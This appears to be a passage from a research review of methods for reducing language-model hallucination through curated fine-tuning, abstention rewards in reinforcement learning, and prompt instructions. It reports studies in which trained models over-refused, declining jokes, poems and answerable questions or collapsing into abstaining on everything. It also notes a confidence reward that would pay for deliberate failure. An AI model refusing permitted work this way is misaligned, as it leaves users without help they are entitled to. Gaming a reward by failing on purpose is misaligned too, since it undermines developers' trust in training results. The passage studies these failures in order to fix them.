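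Fine-tuning a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-2 7B, scoring the biographies it wrote by FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The base model scored 39.1% unaided and 55.4% with a search system. Fine-tuning on the search-assisted biographies produced a model that scored 35.7%, while fine-tuning on the unaided ones gave 37.9%. DPO with the search-assisted biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers lowered the score to 23.5%. The search-assisted biographies probably contained facts the model didn't have, so imitating them meant inventing things.

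FLAME therefore keeps human answers for prompts that don't call for facts, such as requests for a story, and uses answers from the base model for prompts that do. With Llama-2 70B, its supervised stage raised the biography score from 44.7% to 49.5%. False facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and correct ones fell from 21.1 to 19.9. The model kept its ability to follow instructions.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, removed claims the model was uncertain about from human-written answers, a method later work calls UNIT-cut. They measured the model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities it gave to the words, removed roughly the most uncertain quarter of claims, and had GPT-4o join up the rest. Truthfulness rose but helpfulness fell. Even with the best possible cut-off, the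 uncertainty score separated true claims from false ones with a balanced accuracy of only about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One answer through Recall Rewrite

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues compared these approaches under the same conditions and added two of their own. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,468 English prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

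Their main method, Recall Rewrite, tests what the model knows by quizzing it. One of the prompts asks what dark matter is. The volunteer's answer describes a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The method treats it as follows:

1. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into claims. Opinions and other claims that need no special knowledge always stay. Eight claims in this answer do need knowledge.
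2. The teacher writes five questions about each of the eight, worded so as not to give the answer away. One asks what percentage of the universe's matter is dark matter.
3. The base model answers each question twice. All ten answers about the percentage say 27%.
4. The teacher marks every answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. Here all ten contradict it.
5. The claim fails, so the teacher removes it with as small an edit as possible. The other seven claims pass, and the new training answer is the old one without its last sentence.

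Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that support the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must get a supporting answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. The rule requires two supporting answers in case one question leaks the answer. It allows some contradictions because vague questions can have several right answers.

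The deleted claim was true. The model had confused the figure with dark matter's share of all mass and energy, which is about 27%. Recall Rewrite tests only whether the model can recall a claim, so it removes true claims that the model gets wrong and would keep a false claim that the model reliably repeats.

About 79% of the claims that needed knowledge passed. The average rewritten answer had 16.5 claims, down from 18.5. When too little remained to answer the prompt, the teacher replaced the whole answer with a fixed sentence declining for lack of information. It did this for 302 answers.

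The test is sometimes wrong. One training answer says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong city in response to three of them. The claim failed, while a nearly identical claim about the move from Kraków to Warsaw passed. Of the 8,199 claims that the method removed, 19% had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers counted as support.

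Recall is also a narrow measure of knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models store nearly all the facts in its tests but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models can think first, the failure rate falls to 11–12%. A quiz that expects an immediate answer will therefore exclude facts from the training data that a model could reach with some reasoning. This is a concern because Kaplan and colleagues found that training on easy facts can make harder ones less accessible.

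Evidence Rewrite, the other new method, starts from the base model's own answers, as FLAME does. It checks each claim in them against Wikipedia, discards the unsupported ones, and has GPT-4o-mini write a new answer from the rest.

### Fewer false claims, and fewer answers

Becker and colleagues tested the models on 500 biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They also used WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places, products and other subjects, and checked those answers against Google results. About half the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page. "Supported" in the table refers only to claims in answers that a model gave.

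| Training data | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
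| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims on both tests. On biographies, it cut the number of false claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. It also halved the number of true claims, and the model declined to write biographies for half the people.

FLAME's supervised stage helped Llama-2 70B but not the 4-billion-parameter model tested here. Model size may explain the difference, because the smaller model makes more mistakes in its own answers and FLAME trains on those answers without checking them. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the answers first, does better.

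UNIT-cut deserves more attention than the study gives it, because it produced the better result for someone who wants a model that still answers. In biographies, it removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. On WildHalu, it removed about a quarter of the false claims, and the number of true ones rose slightly.

The ranking also depends on how refusals are scored. Becker and colleagues report a version of FActScore that counts every refusal as a perfect answer. On biographies, this score rises from 34.1% with standard SFT to 76.4% with Recall Rewrite. If refusals were left out, the scores would be about 34% and 52%. If they counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would drop from first place to last, with about 26%, and UNIT-cut would lead with about 43%. A fair score for a refusal lies somewhere between zero and perfect. Becker and colleagues warn against reading their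 figure as better factual writing at equal coverage, and call the change "a more conservative response policy".

Part of Recall Rewrite's gain comes from skipping hard subjects. In biographies of the 248 people both models wrote about, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (49% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true). Across all the people, only 36% of standard SFT's claims were true. By this estimate, roughly 12 of the 20 percentage points gained come from declining the harder people and the other 8 from better answers. On WildHalu, where refusals were rarer, about 5 of the nearly 8 points come from better answers.

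Recall Rewrite's refusals were well chosen, at least on biographies. Standard SFT answered 248 of the 252 prompts that Recall Rewrite declined. In 224 of those answers, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and in only one were at least 70% true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, the standard SFT model described a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision, and 21 of its 22 claims were false. The results on WildHalu were less clear-cut, since 8 of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that standard SFT handled well. For example, it made 21 claims about the blood thinner Lovenox, all correct.

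### Does the knowledge match cause the change?

Recall Rewrite shortens answers, removes unknown claims and adds refusals, all at the same time. To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. Each set also had 1,777 ordinary answers, and the sets were designed to differ only in the proportion of known claims in those answers.

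| Known claims in training answers | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% |

All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, yet one declined to write 214 biographies and another declined 4. A plausible explanation is that refusals teach a model to decline when it lacks knowledge only if the other training answers fit that pattern. If the training set also contains confident answers full of facts the model doesn't know, lacking knowledge no longer predicts declining, and the model can't learn the pattern.

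Going from no known claims to half made almost no difference to the share of claims supported, and nearly all the improvement came from going from half to all. If that holds elsewhere, removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. One flaw in the test is that the answers also got shorter as the known share fell, from 16.5 claims to 12.6, because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from. The test also covers only one model and one dataset.

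The refusals also matter a great deal. When Becker and colleagues kept the ordinary Recall Rewrite answers but only 100 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That is slightly below UNIT-cut, with about 2,000 fewer true claims. On biographies, then, Recall Rewrite's large lead over UNIT-cut depends on its refusal examples, not only on quizzing the model about every claim.

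A stricter test for "known" recovers some of the difference. Requiring three supporting questions, with both answers supporting the claim each time, raised the share to 49.8% with the same 100 refusals. Developers can adjust the threshold, but they have to retrain the model each time. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) offers a similar choice between completeness and correctness, and tests it on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B.

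### Refusing too much

UnknownBench mixes answerable questions with an equal number of unanswerable ones, which rest on false premises or invented concepts. On its three parts, Recall Rewrite declined 64%, 66% and 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57%, 44% and 51% for standard SFT. But the published precision figures imply that it also wrongly declined about 23%, 27% and 47% of the answerable questions, roughly double the rates of about 12%, 12% and 24% for standard SFT.

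Average performance on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. The mathematics score fell by 2.3 points, which Becker and colleagues attribute to chance variation between training runs because none of the wrong answers was a refusal. The instruction-following score fell by 3.2 points, entirely because the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. For example, it refused to write a short joke about someone who works at the US tax agency, citing insufficient information.

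This happened because the teacher had replaced some good answers to creative prompts with refusals in the training data, and the model generalised from them. The teacher had also refused to answer a logic puzzle about pizza, even though it had removed no claims from the answer. In 114 of the 302 refusals, at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge had failed the test, and more than half of those 114 refusals replaced answers containing code. Much of this looks fixable. For example, Becker and colleagues suggest never letting the teacher refuse when it has removed no claims.

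Alibaba's own assistant, Qwen 3 Instruct, shows that declining unfamiliar subjects need not make a model so terse. It declined 243 biographies, almost as many as Recall Rewrite, but still made 6,100 supported claims, 60.5% of its total. The comparison isn't controlled, because Alibaba used much more data and additional training stages, and the model may have seen the test material.

Recall Rewrite had similar but smaller effects on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. On biographies, the supported share rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and the number of supported claims fell by 30%. On WildHalu, the supported share rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, refusals rose from 6 to 40, and the number of supported claims fell by 14%. OLMo's developers also published a version that had preference training and RL. It scored lower than the Recall Rewrite model on WildHalu (78.5%) but higher on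 biographies (51.8%), and it gave more supported claims on both.

### What curation costs

Preparing the 3,468 examples for Qwen cost Becker and colleagues $43.98 in GPT-5-mini fees, or about 1.3 cents each. More than half of that paid for writing the questions. At the same rate, a million examples would cost nearly $13,000, which is affordable for a large developer. The base model must also generate up to ten answers for every claim that needs knowledge, two for each of five questions, or as many as 400,000 answers for this small dataset. Becker and colleagues describe the method more as a diagnostic tool than as a way to prepare all of a model's training data. UNIT-cut needs less computation because it calculates uncertainty scores from the model's word probabilities.

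The curated data fit only one base model. For each new base model, a developer can reuse the claims and questions but has to collect new answers, compare them with the claims and rewrite the training data. The teacher's share of this work cost about $14 for Qwen. Deletions made for the old model are unnecessary for any facts the new model has learned.

Dependence on a teacher may be harder to avoid. GPT-5-mini is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter model, and its outputs determine which claims to test, whether an answer counts as support and when to refuse. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Splitting an answer into claims and comparing two sentences probably don't require a stronger model, but the study used only one teacher for Recall Rewrite, so its results don't show how much the choice of teacher matters.

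In exchange, curation leaves a record where a developer can look up the questions, the model's answers and the verdicts for any deleted claim, as in the Warsaw case. This makes the training data easier to inspect, but it does not explain why the finished model gives a particular answer.

Some methods delete nothing from the training answers. *PRISM* (2026) instead changes how the model learns from the words that carry facts. Wu and colleagues also tried training the model to give the full answer and then list its doubtful claims. This preserved helpfulness, but the lists were only slightly better than chance at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%.

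Commercial models usually go through preference training or RL after supervised fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the gains from Recall Rewrite would survive those stages or add to them. Rewards that favour long, detailed answers could undo the gains. When Lin and colleagues applied standard DPO to their conventionally fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, false facts per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

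## What happens when training rewards a model for admitting ignorance?

Curated training answers reduce hallucination indirectly, but reinforcement learning can target it directly because the developer sets the model's score for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Those three scores determine when guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining. How the training algorithm uses them also affects whether the model learns to abstain at the right times.

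### How the scoring works

Most recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that compares a model's answers with each other. A training step goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, often eight.
2. A program or a second model, called a judge, compares each answer with the known correct one and gives it a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
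4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. A KL penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

Suppose a model gives two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The effect on abstention depends on what an abstention earns:

| Response | Advantage if abstaining earns −1 | Advantage if abstaining earns 0 |
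|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |

Training with the first reward discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers, while training with the second encourages them, though less strongly than right answers. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### When abstaining pays

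Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

Answering beats abstaining when $2q - 1 > r$, or

$$q > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

With $r = 0$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $r = 0.3$, the threshold is 65%. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by answering, so it should answer when $r = 0$ but abstain when $r = 0.3$. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, which makes $r = -1$ and lowers the threshold to zero.

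Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic in a proposal for fixing tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the stated threshold. The penalty is therefore 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (Their paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) Some national exams in India use penalties of this kind, as did older versions of the American SAT. When the threshold is stated, a single model can in principle do best at every threshold, whereas with a hidden threshold, a model that abstains often will do better on some tests and one that rarely abstains will do better on others.

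All of this assumes that the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and that training produces the behaviour that earns the most reward.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the simplest version, with $r = 0$. They trained two open models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. A judge model marked the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieval, per 100 questions:

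| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 41% |
| RL, abstaining scored as wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 26% |

Wei and colleagues define "truthfulness" as correct answers minus wrong ones, and TruthRL raised it from 5.3 to 37.2. The fairest comparison is with the other RL model, which was trained on the same questions. Relative to that model, the neutral reward for abstaining led to about 4 fewer correct answers per 100 and 20 fewer wrong ones.

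Without retrieval, TruthRL no longer increased the number of right answers. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama's right answers fell from 32.1 to 31.0 per 100 questions, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6 and its wrong answers from 61.4 to 12.9. After training, it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

The abstentions were reasonably well placed. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model with retrieval abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models answered nearly all of them wrong. It also kept answering questions in a subject it hadn't trained on. On GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training, while R-Tuning abstained on 91.3%.

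Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that zero is best. With $r = 0.5$, the model made fewer errors (15.8 per 100) but gave fewer right answers (50.5), so its truthfulness was 34.7. However, the truthfulness score gives abstentions zero points, as does the reward they preferred. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with $r = 0.5$ would score higher, at about 51.6 compared with 49.2 for the model trained with $r = 0$. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

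### Ordinary RL erodes refusal

Developers often use RL to improve mathematical reasoning, training models on problems that all have solutions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects the way models respond to problems without solutions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%, and the other three models declined at most 1%.

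In one example, the task is to find a number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The original problem states that the list starts at 1, but the altered version omits this. The model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact, and used these for 10% of the training problems. Models received a reward of 1 for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and didn't learn to decline until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. When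 half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for one Qwen model and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The training seemed to carry over to factual questions, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset. But all the solvable test problems were mathematical, so the model may still refuse too many factual questions that it could answer. R-Tuning's result on unanswerable questions has the same limitation. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had edited, and found that about 13% of the edits had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

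### Changing the reward for abstaining

The threshold formula predicts that a higher $r$ will produce more abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. The figures are percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined:

| $r$ | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
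|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Abstention rose with $r$ in both models, as predicted. At $r = -0.5$, the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, and neither model abstained.

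The benefit is less clear. At $r = 0.3$, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. At $r = -0.25$, Qwen gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance.

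On open-ended mathematics problems, RL alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it answered "I don't know" on about 3 problems in 10,000, and RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces. RL did raise its accuracy from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model before RL, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After RL, this version abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, which is about half the original error rate. Compared with RL alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems.

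### When a model abstains on everything

Granite's 100% abstention at $r = 0.3$ is an example of a more general failure that *KARL* calls the "abstention trap" and traces to how GRPO compares answers. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a positive advantage as long as their reward is even slightly higher. Early in training, such groups greatly outnumber those that teach the model to answer instead of abstaining. The model therefore abstains more, which leaves fewer right answers to reward. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. In one of *KARL*'s runs with $r = 0$, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

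GRPO isn't the only cause. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically that more basic RL methods can fail in the same way. Let $p$ be the probability that the model attempts a question, and $v$ the internal score that sets it, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and an abstention earns 0, the training signal on $v$ is

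$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,q - c(1-q) - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the average reward for answering. The last term is the KL penalty's pull toward the starting score $v_0$, with strength $\beta$. The bracketed sum is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. As the model stops answering, the effect of the reward for good answers and the pull toward its original behaviour both fade.

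In their analysis, this collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the model's tendency to abstain is partly shared between questions. Training on hard questions then makes the model abstain on easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer watching that number would see an improvement.

Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. When Granite had to answer every question, it got 46.8% right, below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold, and kept answering. But low initial accuracy doesn't always make a model stop answering entirely. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B initially gave more wrong than right answers on CRAG, and after TruthRL it still attempted about a third of the questions.

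Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture designed to meet the theory's conditions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Its median probability of attempting them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, yet when forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they ran only once, also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

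Their proposed fix is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers when people use it. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the reported confidence, the reward in their experiments is

$$2y + 1 - (y - s)^2$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it would also reward deliberate failure. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that gives a certainly wrong answer and reports 0% earns 1. Adding $2y$ raises the first reward to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1. With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so they don't know whether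 the method would work with confidence stated in words.

### Adjusting the reward to each question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model can answer the question. *KARL* instead sets the reward using the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one answer is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, training starts with a stage in which half the questions give no credit for abstaining.

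On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results per 100 questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| RL, no credit for abstaining | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Fixed rewards, as in TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

*KARL* gave about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones than fixed rewards did. Its advantage was larger on a biomedical set it hadn't trained on, with 57.7 right and 9.5 wrong, compared with 39.0 and 4.0 for fixed rewards. *KARL* presents the method as reducing hallucination without losing accuracy. This is true relative to the untrained model, but the same model reached 56.3 right answers when trained with RL that gave no credit for abstaining, so abstention still reduced accuracy.

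The rule also has a weakness, because one lucky guess is enough to mark a question as answerable. If a model has a 10% chance of being right each time, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 57% of the time, and in those cases training will penalize the model for abstaining.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use a more gradual adjustment. They add $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. Abstentions gain 0.67 when one of six attempts is right and lose 0.67 when five are. Adding the adjustment to the reward instead would change the group average and weaken the signal for right answers, and doing so lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. The gains over fixed rewards were small. TIAR did better on 17 of 31 test sets, which is close to what chance would produce, and Pan and colleagues trained each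 model only once.

Neither adjustment helps a model that already abstains on every question, because all the responses in a group still get the same advantage. A model that never abstains can also get stuck. When *KARL*'s first stage gave no credit for abstaining on any question, the model stopped abstaining completely and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

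### Search agents

Stronger evidence for question-specific rewards comes from search agents, models that run several searches before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining. Under these rewards, the agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below $r$. With $r = 0.05$, that means a chance below 5%, but the agent abstained 99.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models drift toward abstaining because it is easier than carrying out a long search.

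Fine-tuning on examples of successful searches before RL prevented this collapse. They then measured how often the agent could already answer each training question, and set

$$r = 1 - (\text{success rate})^{\gamma}$$

A smaller $\gamma$, called the "courage" factor, makes abstaining less rewarding. An agent whose success rate hasn't changed breaks even at 50% with $\gamma = 1$ and at about 25% with $\gamma = 0.2$. A further correction lowers $r$ whenever the agent abstains more often than expected.

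With the question-specific reward at $\gamma = 0.2$, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from 55 to 53. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced almost the same number of wrong answers, about 27, but only 49 right ones, about four fewer than the question-specific reward.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, which worked for Shi and colleagues, had unpredictable results here. When these questions made up 30% of the training questions, the agent that had learned from successful searches still abstained less than 2% of the time, while one trained from scratch abstained on 52% of questions.

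### One model for many thresholds

Each of these methods fixes a level of caution during training, although a medical user and a quiz player may want different levels. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt failed, and the model's error rate barely changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a penalty of 9 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1. Most groups had only one or two distinct rewards, so the model rarely received any information about the threshold. Che and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They calculate that when a model rarely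 answers, GRPO makes any penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down all three rewards at high thresholds, which stops large penalties from dominating training and leaves the break-even point unchanged. Across eight benchmarks, as the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold.

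### What these methods need

All of these rewards depend on knowing the right answer. That is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for free text, where most of the studies use a judge model. The judge that Pan and colleagues used for evaluation agreed with people 82.3% of the time. They also used it to assign rewards in training, so the model being trained learns the judge's mistakes too. Some researchers instead take the reward from the model's own activations, which has different risks.

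Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance is harder to apply to long answers, which mix true and false claims. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave partial credit for each fact in a model's reasoning that Wikipedia supported, even if the final answer was wrong. The gains were small. Ordinary fine-tuning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted from 1.9% to 4.1%, and training with KnowRL's reward then raised it to 4.6%.

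Repeated sampling makes training compute-intensive. Pan and colleagues used about 107 GPU-hours for just 20 training steps on 656 questions, and Shi and colleagues used about 150 GPU-hours for each of their larger models. RL also doesn't provide the claim-by-claim record that curated training answers do.

Training also requires access to the weights, or a provider that offers RL as a service. Most people who use a commercial chatbot have neither, so they can change only their prompts.

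## How far do instructions in the prompt reduce false answers?

An instruction changes how a model uses the information it has, but adds no information unless it contains some, such as a document that a search system puts in the prompt. For example, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that abstaining would score no points, the model guessed more often but had no more information than before. Similarly, an instruction to be careful can prevent a false answer only if the model has some indication that the answer is doubtful and acts on it.

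Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message. Users can also add instructions to their questions.

### Permission to abstain

The simplest instruction lets the model decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a typical wording: "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'." Such instructions sometimes fail completely. DeepSeek-V3 was given one and still produced three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

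Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Only 10 of the 50 questions came with text that answered them. The rest had no useful text, two contradictory sources, or a demand for a confident answer. With the instruction, the share of questions that got false or unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

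GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-abstention, but ten questions are far too few to estimate a rate.

The instruction worked less well on the weakest model. In another test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions without any supporting text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all of them, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so the test measures how well the models follow an instruction more than how truthful they are. All three models are old.

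A more precise instruction states how confident the model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses their wording, "Answer only if you are >75% confident", with a 3-point penalty for mistakes. It also tests a version with no penalty, in which a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.75. Under both rules, abstaining gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 75%, so a model that chose by expected score would respond the same way to both.

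Models don't seem to weigh the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for errors on three sets of questions, from school math to expert-level problems. Even when the penalty was so high that models should have declined most questions, they answered almost all of them. He et al. did get a model to abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but only by training it with reinforcement learning.

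The effect of an abstention instruction also depends on how cautious the model already is. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama described only 30% incorrectly, compared with 59% for Gemma, because it declined far more often. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, so telling them to be more careful could easily suppress more correct answers than false ones. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should also explain where the user could find reliable information, and a prompt can include this instruction.

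### Warnings about false premises

Users sometimes unknowingly include false information in their questions. A line in the prompt such as "Some of the details below may be wrong" can warn the model.

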